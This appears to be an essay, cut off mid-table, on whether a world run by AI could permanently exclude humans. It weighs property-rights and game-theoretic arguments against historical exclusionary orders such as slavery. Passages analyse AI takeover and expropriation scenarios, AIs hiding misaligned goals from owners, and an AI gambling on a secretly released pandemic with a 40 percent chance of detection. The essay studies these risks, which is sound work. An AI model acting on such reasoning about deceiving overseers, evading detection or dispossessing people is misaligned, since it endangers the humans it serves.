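# Could an AI-centred order exclude some groups indefinitely? The evidence from long-lasting exclusionary societies

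## The dispute and its terms

An exclusionary order is a lasting social system that denies a defined group basic rights that it gives its members, such as the rights to own property, move freely, marry or take part in government. Slavery in the United States and apartheid in South Africa are examples. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a world run largely by AI would become another. Some expect that it would have to protect everybody, because excluding one group would endanger or impoverish the rest. Others answer that slavery and caste lasted for centuries in societies that kept firm rules among their own members.

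The disagreement surfaced in 2025 in the comments under MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay posted on August 5 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has studied the technical side of AI safety for two decades, and it wrote the essay to introduce AI as an extinction threat. *The Problem* argues that developers do not know how to give an AI the goals they want it to have. It also argues that an AI far more capable than humans would come into conflict with them over power and resources, because both help with almost any goal. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively in the near term.

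One commenter, Roko Mijic, thought this misread how the world works, because many competing AI firms would all want a stable property system. Mijic allowed that such a system might exclude humans and treat them as people now treat farm animals, but thought this outcome would be hard to reach step by step from present arrangements. Mijic thought the system would more likely try to be "maximally inclusive to maximize adoption", as Bitcoin is.

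Another commenter replied with the example of American slavery. From the 1700s to the mid-1800s, the United States had strong property law and rule of law, yet white Americans could own black Americans and take the product of their work. The commenter thought such an arrangement "sadly quite stable" when the insiders have the force and a clear mark separates them from outsiders, and saw such a mark between AIs and humans. A short reply argued that it is hard to say which groups can combine against others, since white Germans fought white Englishmen and each side looked for allies among peoples much less like themselves.

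Elsewhere in the same thread, one participant predicted that AI agents far smarter than today's firms would dispossess all ordinary humans by legal means, then corrected "all" to "most", and described a future in which a trillion AIs and a handful of humans do well while everyone else loses. Mijic found it quite plausible that an existing elite would use AI to take things from other people, but added that this was a long way from a war between AIs and humans. The two agreed about one excluded group and differed about another, though they had seemed flatly opposed. The terms therefore need careful definition before historical evidence can help resolve the dispute.

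### Orders, insiders and focal points

An AI-centred order is a society in which AI systems, or the people who control them, do most of the work and hold most of the power. An order's insiders are those its rules protect, and everyone else is an outsider. In an AI-centred order the insiders might be AIs, the owners of AIs, or everybody, so the definition does not imply that anyone is excluded.

Not every harsh society is exclusionary. A tyrant who robs all subjects alike draws no line between members and the rest. Nor is a society with many poor people exclusionary if the poor can own things, go to court and vote on the same terms as the rich. Some cases are borderline. Commenters in the LessWrong thread listed slavery, coverture (the common-law rule that put a wife's property under her husband's control) and the legal status of children. Coverture fits the definition fairly well, but childhood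 fits it badly because every child who lives long enough grows out of it, and the adults who write the rules were once children.

Several commenters preferred to compare humans under AI with animals under humans. People have taken land from nearly every other species and given almost none of them rights. The comparison has some force where the gap in ability is very wide. But animals cannot make or keep contracts, so how humans treat them cannot show how an order treats outsiders who are able to take part in it. Enslaved people and members of excluded castes were able to take part, so human history is the better test for most of what follows.

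An inclusive-convergence argument is any argument that an AI-centred order would tend to extend its protections to every group because exclusion undermines itself. Such arguments rest on the insiders' own interests rather than on AIs being kind. Most versions rest on the fear of expropriation, which means taking a group's property without its consent or fair payment.

Much of the debate also rests on the idea of a focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Suppose two friends agree to meet at noon in a town neither knows, but forget to say where and cannot call each other. Both will probably go to the main railway station, even if the town hall or the market is no farther away, because each expects the other to think of it. Economists also call this a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling.

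*Property as coordination minimization*, a LessWrong post about why property exists, takes up David Friedman's argument that a society's laws and customs are a large network of Schelling points. In his example, Friedman does nothing if his neighbour grows ugly flowers but retaliates if the neighbour dumps garbage on his lawn, even though the flowers might bother him more. Both men know which acts will bring a response, so neither has to keep testing the other.

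The difficulty in the case of AI is that more than one property rule could serve as a focal point. If AIs had settled on "nobody takes anybody's property", taking from humans would damage a rule that protects the AIs too. Under the rule "nobody takes a member's property", they could take everything humans own and leave their own arrangements as they were. Both rules are simple enough to coordinate on, and the American law of slavery was a version of the second.

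### What outsiders lose

Exclusion comes in degrees, and evidence about one degree does not carry over automatically to another.

In the mildest form, outsiders keep their homes, savings and personal liberties but have no say in government. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes something close to this, which it calls peaceful disempowerment. Humans would lose much of their relative share of wealth, prestige and decision-making, but the AIs would not steal humanity's wealth or subvert the law so far that humans lost all their rights. Whether this is exclusion depends on the details. Humans who can vote but are always outvoted by a far larger number of AIs have lost their influence but not their right to vote, whereas a legal bar on voting would take away both. The two situations might feel much the same to live in, but the second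 is easier to make worse because the barred group has no formal way to object to the next restriction.

Being exploited for labour is a heavier loss. Insiders want the outsiders' work and prevent them from refusing, bargaining or leaving, as in slavery and serfdom. Such an order involves dependence, meaning that the insiders need something the outsiders supply, such as labour, taxes or soldiers. Dependence gives the insiders a reason to keep the outsiders alive. It also gives the outsiders a little leverage, because they can slow down, run away or rebel.

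The most serious degree of exclusion is being dispossessed or removed. The insiders want what the outsiders have, usually land, and have little or no use for the people on it. English landowners partly did this when they enclosed common fields and pastures. One of the LessWrong commenters argued that enclosure had destroyed the peasants' way of life to enrich an elite. Another replied that it had probably raised farm output a great deal and helped bring about the first lasting rise in living standards for every class, though many people were worse off at first. The first commenter was judging enclosure by its effect on the people who lost the commons, and the second by its effect on England as a whole. A question about outsiders calls for the first measure, because a country's economy can do well while a group within it is ruined.

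Enclosure left the villagers alive and in demand as wage workers. Removal goes further, to expulsion or killing, and its extreme is the extinction that MIRI predicts. A legislature in which AIs held nearly all the votes could remove humans lawfully and without open violence, by raising taxes on land until no human could afford to live anywhere.

Removal also differs from the milder degrees in that it cannot be undone. A society that has denied a group the vote for two hundred years can still grant it, but a society that has killed the group cannot reverse that, even if its members come to regret it. Any inclusive-convergence argument that relies on a slow process, through revolt or a change of heart, therefore holds only if the outsiders survive long enough for that process to happen.

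### Who is outside

The excluded group may be all humans. MIRI and Mijic were disputing this case, and most people have it in mind when they ask whether property rights would survive advanced AI. A commenter on Simon Lermen's *On owning galaxies*, a LessWrong post of January 2026, conceded that their survival was not obvious but defended it as one scenario among many. The commenter thought that nobody would get anything if the AIs were misaligned, meaning that their goals differed from those their makers intended, but saw a strong possibility that AIs would keep doing roughly what they do now, which is to follow a specification in the spirit in which a company wrote it.

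That second possibility adds another excluded group, humans without a stake in AI. If AIs faithfully follow a specification, much depends on who writes it and for whom. The insiders would then include some humans, perhaps very few, and the outsiders would be people who own no share of the AIs and whose work nobody needs to buy. This case is in some ways the most familiar, since human elites have excluded other humans many times. It also allows for sympathy and family ties between insiders and outsiders, which may be missing where all the insiders are machines.

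The AIs themselves may also be outsiders, as they are now. They do a growing amount of work and own nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, and the prospect of further trades would make peace a better strategy than attack for each side. The purpose is largely to protect humans. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, Salib argues that these rights would make AIs less likely to try to take over.

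Historical parallels fit the three groups differently. American planters wanted the labour of the people they enslaved, and AI companies want the labour of AIs, so slavery is a fairly close parallel to an order that excludes AIs. It is a looser parallel for humans whose labour has become worthless, who would be more like people whose land a conqueror wanted empty. The commenter who cited slavery to show what AIs might do to humans was therefore using an exploited group to predict the fate of one that might have nothing left to exploit. The parallel does hold for the commenter's main concern, whether insiders can keep rules among themselves while breaking them towards others. It is a much weaker guide to how long the outsiders would survive.

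### What a historical case can prove

One exclusionary order that lasted, and did not weaken from internal causes, is enough to refute the claim that exclusion always undermines itself, but not the claim that it usually does. Mijic called inclusion more likely and granted that a system without humans was possible. American slavery therefore does not contradict Mijic's prediction, but it is a reason to be less confident in it.

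Testing a claim about what usually happens requires a count of cases, which is easy to get wrong because people mostly remember the exclusionary orders that lasted. If an attempt to exclude a group collapsed after six years, it may have left few records and no name. A list that omits such failures will make exclusion look more durable than it was.

The word "undermines" is also a problem because it sets no time limit. American slavery ended in the 1860s, and a defender of inclusive convergence can say that this confirms the argument, but could have said the same had slavery ended in 1960. History can test the claim only if it includes a limit, for instance that exclusion destroys itself within a few generations. The cause of the ending matters too. The fall of an order supports the argument if the burdens of maintaining it became unbearable, but an order conquered by a foreign army might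 otherwise have lasted for centuries.

Not every long-lived case bears on Mijic's point about reaching exclusion step by step, either. Most of the people enslaved in America had never held rights under American law, so their owners did not have to strip them of any. Humans today, by contrast, hold nearly all property. A closer test would be a group that had secure rights within an order and then lost them while the order continued for everyone else. The English commoners who lost their grazing land are a partial example.

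Lasting a few centuries is far from lasting indefinitely. The hazard rate of an order is the chance that it ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Suppose this is a constant 1 percent. The chance of lasting *t* years is then 0.99 to the power *t*, or about 37 percent for a century, 8 percent for 250 years and roughly 4 in 100,000 for a thousand. Out of a dozen such orders, one on average would reach its 250th year. It would look very solid to anyone living in it, but its chance of ending the next year would still be 1 percent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an order would need a constant hazard rate of about 1 in 1.4 million. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society becomes so stable that it will very probably last for an extremely long time. A record of orders that lasted 200 or 300 years cannot establish lock-in without some reason to think that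 the hazard rate in an AI-centred order would be far lower than in any human one, or would keep falling.

### Three positions

The best-known inclusive-convergence argument holds that taking one group's property endangers everyone's. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* and in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AIs with property would leave humans alone because each would fear losing its own property next. A different argument for inclusion is that closed orders eventually open because they take a lot of resources to maintain, their outsiders revolt, and moral criticism weakens insiders' belief in them. A third view opposes both arguments, holding that insiders can exclude one group and still trust one another, provided everyone can see who is excluded and expects that not to change.

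These positions differ on whether insiders can be confident that the exclusion of others will never be extended to them, and on whether insiders would need anything that outsiders supply. They also differ on how much harm outsiders could do to an order defended by AI, and on whether AIs would be open to moral criticism at all.

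## The argument that taking one group's property endangers everyone's

The fullest version of this argument comes from Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In his version, the group at risk is all humans. On the podcast AXRP, Assadi and the host, Daniel Filan, pictured a world around the year 2100 in which several kinds of AI do practically all the work and trade with one another. Humans live on the income from land, shares and other investments. They no longer own the AIs, which could easily take everything humans do own. Assadi thinks the AIs would hold back, mainly because the theft would damage relations among the AIs themselves.

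The argument starts with two benefits of property. It settles who may use what, so nobody has to search for an empty house each night. It also rewards effort, since a restaurant owner who keeps the profit has a reason to clean the floors. Both benefits depend on owners expecting to keep what they have. If a strong group takes everything from a weak one, other owners see that they could be next, so they work and invest less. Even an AI that felt safe would be worse off, because its suppliers would produce less for it to buy. Taking human property could therefore cost the AIs more than the property was worth.

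This argument doesn't depend on AIs liking humans, fearing them or trading with them. Assadi thinks it doesn't depend on AIs having human values either, because respect for property is not an instinct. Hunter-gatherer bands, for example, expect a hunter to share the kill, and they ridicule, shun and sometimes murder one who refuses. If large societies came to respect property because it was useful, AIs could do so for the same reason.

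Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because people everywhere would stop trusting that their property was safe, which would be an economic disaster.

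The Alaska example is a thought experiment, so it cannot show which of these reasons matters. Filan pointed out on AXRP that Alaskans would fight back, and that Americans elsewhere are in much the same position as Alaskans. Someone in Ohio can easily imagine that Ohio will be next because the two states are so similar, but AIs are very different from humans.

Assadi also describes a case in which the line between insiders and outsiders moved. Martin Niemöller, the German pastor associated with the words "first they came", supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. Insiders can misjudge where exclusion will stop. But the fear of being next protects outsiders only if insiders feel it before such a regime takes power, and Niemöller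 recognised the danger afterwards.

### What happened when states took property

Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy between 1918 and 1921, as evidence that insecure property ruins an economy. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized peasants' crops and tried to eliminate private trade. On AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Lenin had predicted that socialism would prevail within half a year, but he gave up the attempt to abolish property within a few years.

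These figures are broadly right, though the one for industry fits large factories better than industry as a whole. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* puts large-scale industry in 1921 at about a fifth of its 1913 level, but all industry, including small workshops, at nearly a third. Farm output stood at about 60 percent. Because 1913 was before the First World War, the fall includes the effects of that war and the civil war, and nobody can attribute all of it to expropriation. The economy recovered once Lenin allowed private trade again, which suggests that the policy did real harm, but peace returned at about the same time.

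A bigger problem with using War Communism as evidence is that it threatened nearly everyone who owned anything. It shows what happens when no property is safe, whereas AIs that took only from humans would be targeting one group of owners.

The Portuguese Inquisition is a closer match. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on how it treated merchants from families that had converted from Judaism. The Inquisition took all its victims' assets, and it knew that many of these merchants were rich. Once it had imprisoned a merchant, his creditors could not recover their loans. Foreign merchants therefore became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general.

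Expropriating one marked group did hurt others, as we would expect from Assadi's argument, but the damage did not stop the Inquisition. Emmer explains that the Inquisition had a large degree of autonomy, and that the king and the nobility could do little about the church's policies. The Inquisition kept the proceeds while the whole country bore the losses. A faction of AIs in a similar position might go on robbing humans even if AIs as a whole would be better off if it stopped.

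### Three other rules that AIs might settle on

Assadi accepts that the present system of property is not the only possible focal point, and considers three alternatives.

Under one of them, a single superintelligent AI owns everything. Assadi concedes that the argument would then fail, because such an AI would have no trading partners to frighten. One AI could come to own everything if AI began to improve its own software faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether this acceleration happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

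Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has exceeded 1 in recent years. But in those years AI companies were also adding chips and data. A runaway improvement would happen too fast for anyone to build many more chips, and the AIs would have to produce all the new data themselves. In January 2026, Assadi therefore put the chance at 5 to 10 percent. AIs have since taken on a growing share of the laboratories' research, so the estimate deserves less weight now.

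If progress is gradual, Assadi expects a long period in which AIs are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. During that time they would earn wages, buy assets and find trading partners under human law. By the time they no longer needed human workers, they would depend on the same legal system that protected human owners. Much of the argument depends on this order of events, because AIs that became powerful before they had anything to lose would have no such reason to preserve the system.

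Another possible rule would reserve property for beings with superhuman skill at coordination. If AIs could act as one, they would not need property to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts they could. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when each has private information or cannot bind its future self. Neural networks are also too opaque for one AI to prove its intentions by showing another its code. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce a treaty, but one could hide a flaw in it.

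AIs might still coordinate much better than humans, even if imperfectly. Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The seller may understand nothing about Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon does not take his cart. Filan replied on AXRP that humans might be more like ants, unable to understand the arrangements that matter to AIs. Assadi answered that nobody can explain an offer to an ant. A person who understands simple trades can take part in them, at least if both sides started under the same property system.

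The last alternative is that only AIs own property, simply because they are AIs. Mijic's critics worry most about this exclusionary order. Assadi observes that most of the ways to divide a population never lead to war, and that few wars aim at extermination. AIs might as easily join coalitions with humans as unite against them. In Assadi's view, denying AIs rights is the surest way to make them see humans as a single enemy. After Haiti's slave revolt, for example, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of all the French there in 1804. Giving AIs property would make the division between them and humans less sharp.

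These are reasons to think AIs might not settle on such a rule, but they do not show that the rule would break down if AIs did settle on it. This is therefore the weakest of Assadi's three rejections.

Assadi thinks property rights for AIs would reduce the danger to humans but not remove it. On AXRP, Assadi put the chance of something like extinction or human slavery at 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. Assadi also expects that AIs will eventually own most property and that some people will lose theirs in future wars and revolutions.

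### Competition and a shared law

Mijic reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition. Mijic expects dozens or hundreds of AI designs, running as thousands to quintillions of copies and organised into rival firms. If a cat food company set out to conquer the world so it could make as much cat food as it liked, competitors would take its customers while it plotted, and governments that specialise in preventing coups would probably defeat it. An AI firm that turned to theft would likewise face all the other AI firms, as well as governments with AIs of their own.

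This is a good reason to doubt that one firm would seize everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that the firms would act together, for instance by backing a law that transferred human land to all of them. No firm would then break the rules, and the police would enforce the transfer. Mijic thinks such a regime would be hard to reach step by step, and opposes efforts to slow AI down or concentrate it in a few hands, arguing that they would make a sudden break easier.

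The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values than about whether robots and humans share a law that keeps the peace. He thought humans could do well even among far more capable robots if the robots applied the same law to humans as to each other. That is a big assumption, because in an exclusionary order the excluded group does not get the same law as everyone else.

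Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, deals with an earlier stage, when AIs are the outsiders and are not yet strong enough to take over. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's has reason to hide them, because the owner can modify it or shut it down. Barnett would let such AIs own property and make contracts, so that they could pursue their goals openly. For example, an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money and buy them. Fraud or violence would put that at risk, because the AI could not buy paperclips if it were imprisoned or shut down.

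One commenter on Barnett's post objected that an AI will look for ways around any legal limit. Barnett replied that people also want different things and mostly live in peace, and cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that war between rational parties comes from failures of bargaining. The commenter then imagined an AI that could double its expected wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. The AI might well take the gamble. If it bargained instead, it would be committing extortion, and it could demand more five minutes later. Legal rights give an AI something to lose, but they deter it only from crimes that are likely to be detected.

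In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also argues that controlling AIs by threat makes them more likely to deceive, and proposes a social contract that would benefit both humans and AIs.

### The argument as a game

Salib and Goldstein formally modelled this argument with two players, humans and AIs. Under present law a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it, so each side has reason to fear the other. Each can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second, in arbitrary units.

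| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing if they don't. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same holds for humans. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

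One might try to escape the prisoner's dilemma by protecting AIs from deletion while still making them work for their owners. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans then get 3,500 and the AIs 1,500, which is enough to make obedience better than revolt. But this works only for some payoffs. Humans must give the AIs more than 1,000, or the AIs will fight, and must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AIs alone. Both shares come out of what a lone attacker would win, so that amount must exceed 4,000. At 3,999, no version of the protection works, even though the two sides are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the protection gives to AIs also reduces the humans' share, so AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last.

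Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Without a contract, a seller fears delivering goods and not being paid, and a buyer fears paying and not receiving the goods, so they don't trade and each gets 1. If a court will enforce the deal, they trade and each gets 3. Humans and AIs could not use a contract to promise never to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But they could make many small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. After 1,667 trades each side would have 5,001, slightly more than the prize for a successful attack. Property rights let the AIs keep what they earn, and the right to sue for harm prevents people from using threats to bargain.

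The model leaves out the chance that the trading will stop. If that chance is *p* after each trade, each side's expected total is 3/*p*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *p* is below about 1 in 1,667. That condition may not be hard to meet, because the two sides could make billions of contracts. A foreseeable end to the trading is more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation holds in the model only if the number of rounds is not fixed in advance. If AIs knew when human work would lose its value, they would do better to attack once fewer than 1,667 trades remained, and humans who expected this would have a reason to attack even earlier.

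Rights do not rule out mutual attack either. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack and mutual trade are both stable. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would then be giving up income they could have taken by force, which the AIs could read as a sign that humans meant to cooperate.

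### Whether human labour must stay useful

These authors disagree most about what happens when AIs no longer need human workers. Salib and Goldstein say their scheme would then fail. AIs might still buy land or materials from humans, but only until the AIs owned those resources.

One argument is that human work could keep its value for a long time, even after AIs are better at everything. Suppose a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could complete her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI might hire people for the same reason if it was short of something that people do not use. If specialised chips were scarce, it could pay humans to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work. But if energy was scarce, humans would be competing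 for it just by staying alive, and the AI would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

Assadi rejects the premise, arguing that even if humans were "pure rentiers", people who live entirely on what they own, robbing them would weaken everyone's property rights. Mijic and Hanson agree, and both compare future humans to retired people. Barnett's post relies more on gains from trade, though it focuses on AIs of roughly human ability.

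The evidence favours the more modest claim over Assadi's, which would mean that human safety does not depend on which resource is scarce. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases people had something to gain from the other side's prosperity. Support for Assadi's stronger claim would have to come from a group that was of no use to the insiders, but that they spared because they feared the precedent. The people in Assadi's examples mostly had something to offer, such as the Alaskans' labour, the food Russian peasants supplied to the cities, and the ice cream sold by the man on the beach.

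Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that people's property would be safe, but not that they would have an income. In an AI-centred order with perfectly secure property, a person who owned nothing and whose work nobody wanted would have neither savings nor wages. The argument therefore offers little reassurance about humans without a stake in AI unless they own something else.

### A group that produces nothing

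Filan's main objection to this argument, made on AXRP, is that AIs could take property only from those who do no useful work. Property is valuable because it lets those who do useful work coordinate and gives them a reason to invest. If humans do no useful work, protecting their property adds little to output. Working AIs would keep their property, so they would still be safe and have a reason to invest.

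Assadi replied by imagining three kinds of AI, ranked from the least capable A models through the B models to the most capable C models. All three do useful work, and humans do none. Suppose the B and C models propose to take everything humans own because humans are useless. The A models can foresee becoming useless too, with savings but nothing to sell, and the others could then treat them the same way. The A models therefore have a reason to defend humans now, and so do the B models if they also expect better models to replace them.

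The C models might never become obsolete. Assadi suggested that even then they would hold back from theft, because the lesser AIs might respond by going on strike or demanding higher wages. Filan imagined C models doing 60 percent of the work and lesser AIs the other 40, and noted that the C models could destroy the lesser AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror has been able to do. Assadi answered that the doomed AIs might wreck their own hardware first. The economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, but the C models could build new ones to replace those they destroyed.

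The risk needed to deter AIs from taking human property depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth, and the AIs can take it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already has, but the theft adds a chance *p* that any given AI will later lose everything. An AI that takes part multiplies its wealth by 1/(1 − *s*) and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it loses if *p* is greater than *s*. An added risk of 3 percent is therefore enough to deter the theft if humans own 2 percent of all wealth, but even an added risk of 50 percent is not enough if they own 60 percent.

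This gives Assadi a partial answer to Filan. AIs may lose little by removing humans who produce nothing, but they would also gain little if those humans owned little. The dangerous time would be earlier, when AIs had become strong enough to take human property and humans still owned most of it. Fear of the precedent would then protect humans poorly, and they would need some other protection, such as the value of their work.

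The reply also holds only if an AI would mind becoming obsolete. Assadi proposes property only for AIs whose desires persist from one situation to another, but even such an AI might care about a result in the world rather than its own bank balance. It could leave its property to a newer model with the same goal and lose nothing. Engineers might also keep upgrading old models so that they never fell behind. Assadi asked why humans could not have upgrades too. Filan thought this would be harder, because designers can build AIs to accept upgrades, but the human brain did not evolve to accept them.

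The reply also depends on AI progress continuing, or at least on the economy continuing to change. Filan could imagine AIs eventually reaching the best possible design, but Assadi thought that changes in social arrangements, or even in fashion, might still put an old model out of work. This is the easiest assumption to grant, since Filan agreed that AIs would probably keep improving for some time after overtaking humans.

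Many AIs must also show restraint at once. Filan suggested that each might have a 0.5 percent chance of starting to take property, and that once one had started, the others would have less reason to refrain. With 200 such AIs acting independently, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one would start. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police one another.

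The most doubtful assumption is that the A models, after seeing humans lose everything, would conclude that useless owners lose their property. That conclusion should make them afraid, because they will be useless one day. But they might instead conclude that humans lost their property because they were human, which would give the A models much less to fear, since an obsolete AI is still an AI. The B and C models could encourage them to think so by passing a law that took property explicitly from humans and guaranteed the savings of every retired AI. Assadi's reply would then work only if the A models doubted that the guarantee would last.

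## The argument that cost, revolt and moral criticism open closed orders

Insiders who are certain they will never lose their property may still have reasons to let outsiders in. The arguments from cost, revolt and moral criticism are older than the debate about AI, and the economists and philosophers who developed them were mostly thinking about human societies.

### The cost of shutting people out

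The economist Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that a prejudiced employer acts as if outsiders cost more than they do, treating a wage of *w* as *w*(1 + *d*), where *d* measures the strength of the prejudice. Suppose insiders earn $100 a day and equally skilled outsiders earn $80. An employer with a *d* of 0.3 treats the $80 as $104 and hires insiders. A rival without the prejudice hires outsiders, saves $20 a day on each worker, and can cut prices or buy up prejudiced firms. As such rivals grow, they bid up outsiders' wages. Prejudiced employers therefore lose profits and may eventually lose their firms.

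Competition weakens discrimination only if some employers are free to hire outsiders. A law that bars outsiders from skilled jobs, as in apartheid South Africa, binds unprejudiced employers too. So does a custom, such as caste, that punishes anyone who breaks it. Competition also does little if customers are prejudiced, because a firm that hires outsiders then loses sales. Some insiders may also gain from exclusion. In Becker's model, discrimination by white Americans raises the wages of white workers, although it lowers the income of white owners of capital.

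Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a related claim about whole countries in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). What they call inclusive institutions give most people secure property, impartial courts and the freedom to enter any trade. Extractive institutions take income from most people for the benefit of a few. An extractive country can grow quickly for a time, as the Soviet Union did when it moved peasants into factories. But lasting growth needs new firms and technologies, which rulers often block to protect their own position.

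Rulers who have grown rich by extraction can spend the money on staying in power, so Acemoglu and Robinson do not conclude that extractive countries open up on their own. Such a country may stay closed for centuries while others overtake it. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025), a commentary on their work, contrasts it with Seymour Martin Lipset's 1959 theory that economic growth leads in a straight line to democracy.

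Exclusion can be expensive. In 1960, 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers were white men, and by 2010 the figure was 62 percent. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, and the only job she could get was as a legal secretary. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much the country gained as such barriers fell.

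In their model, each person is born with a different amount of talent for each occupation and picks the one that offers the most, given the pay, the cost of training and any discrimination. The crucial assumption is that women and Black Americans have the same spread of innate talent as white men. If few of them enter an occupation, and the pay gap there does not explain it, the shortfall is attributed to a barrier. For white women in law and medicine, the barrier was about 10 in 1960 and below 2 by 2010. If wage discrimination were the only barrier, a value of 10 would mean that these women received a tenth of what their work was worth.

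Hsieh and colleagues then recalculated growth with the barriers held constant, while technology, schooling and preferences changed as they had in reality. They found that falling barriers accounted for 41.5 percent of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. Most of this came from white women, who are a large part of the population. Black men and women together contributed about 5 percentage points. Some of the gain came from women moving from housework into paid work, and counting the housework they gave up lowers the share of growth due to falling barriers to about a third.

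The estimate depends on people choosing jobs by talent. If they chose purely by taste, falling barriers would explain less than 6 percent of growth, or about a fifth if changing social norms are included. Pay data suggest that talent matters more. Pay rose little in occupations that attracted a growing share of young white men, whereas it would have risen more if people chose mainly by taste. Across their main versions of the model, Hsieh and colleagues put the share of growth at 20 to 40 percent.

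The same model gives a reason to doubt that cost will open a closed order. White men's wages ended up about 11 percent lower than if the barriers had stayed, because many white men lost their places in the best-paid occupations. Exclusion cost the country a great deal but raised white men's wages, so those who considered only their pay had a reason to keep the barriers.

Cost matters in an AI-centred order only if exclusion wastes abilities that the insiders could otherwise use. If the order excludes all humans, or those without a stake in AI, it may waste very little. Hsieh and colleagues could reasonably assume that women and Black Americans were as talented as white men, but nobody could assume that humans are as capable as AIs that do every job better and more cheaply.

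Companies already use AIs' abilities without giving them rights, so excluding AIs would be costly only if AIs worked better, or more honestly, when working for themselves.

Acemoglu and Robinson's version also needs a more open rival that can overtake the closed order, and a single worldwide order would have no such rival. Institutions can be inclusive for some groups and extractive for others. If AIs founded all the new firms and invented all the new technologies, an order open to every AI but closed to every human might grow about as fast as one open to both.

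### Revolt and the vote

Outsiders who have nothing to offer may still be able to do harm. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that rich Europeans in the nineteenth century gave poor men the vote, even though the poor were likely to use it to tax the rich, because the rich feared revolution and had no other way to appease them.

In the model, a rich minority governs and sets taxes. In most years the poor are too disorganised to rebel, but each year they have a probability *q* of getting the chance. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy. The poor divide what is left and the rich get nothing. Taxes cannot rise above a certain rate, because people would then switch to work that the state cannot tax.

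The poor gain from a revolt if the rich have a larger share of total income than the share the revolt would destroy. Acemoglu (2026) derives this condition in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures at MIT. It holds because the poor take what the rich had but lose what the fighting destroys.

A hypothetical society has 80 poor people who earn 1 each a year and 20 rich people who earn 16 each. Total income is 400, and the rich have 80 percent of it. If a revolt destroyed 70 percent of the economy, 120 would be left, or 1.5 for each poor person. That is more than they earn now, so they would gain by revolting.

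Suppose the highest workable tax is 25 percent and the government shares the revenue equally among all 100 people. Each person pays a quarter of their income and gets 1 back, which leaves a poor person with 1.75 and a rich person with 13. Suppose also that the poor get a chance to revolt in one year out of ten, and that everyone values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. An income of 1 a year for ever is then worth 10 today. The table shows what each outcome is worth in a year when the poor could revolt.

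| Outcome | Value to each poor person | Value to each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 160 |
| The rich pay the highest transfers, but only in years when revolt is possible | 11.4 | 154.3 |
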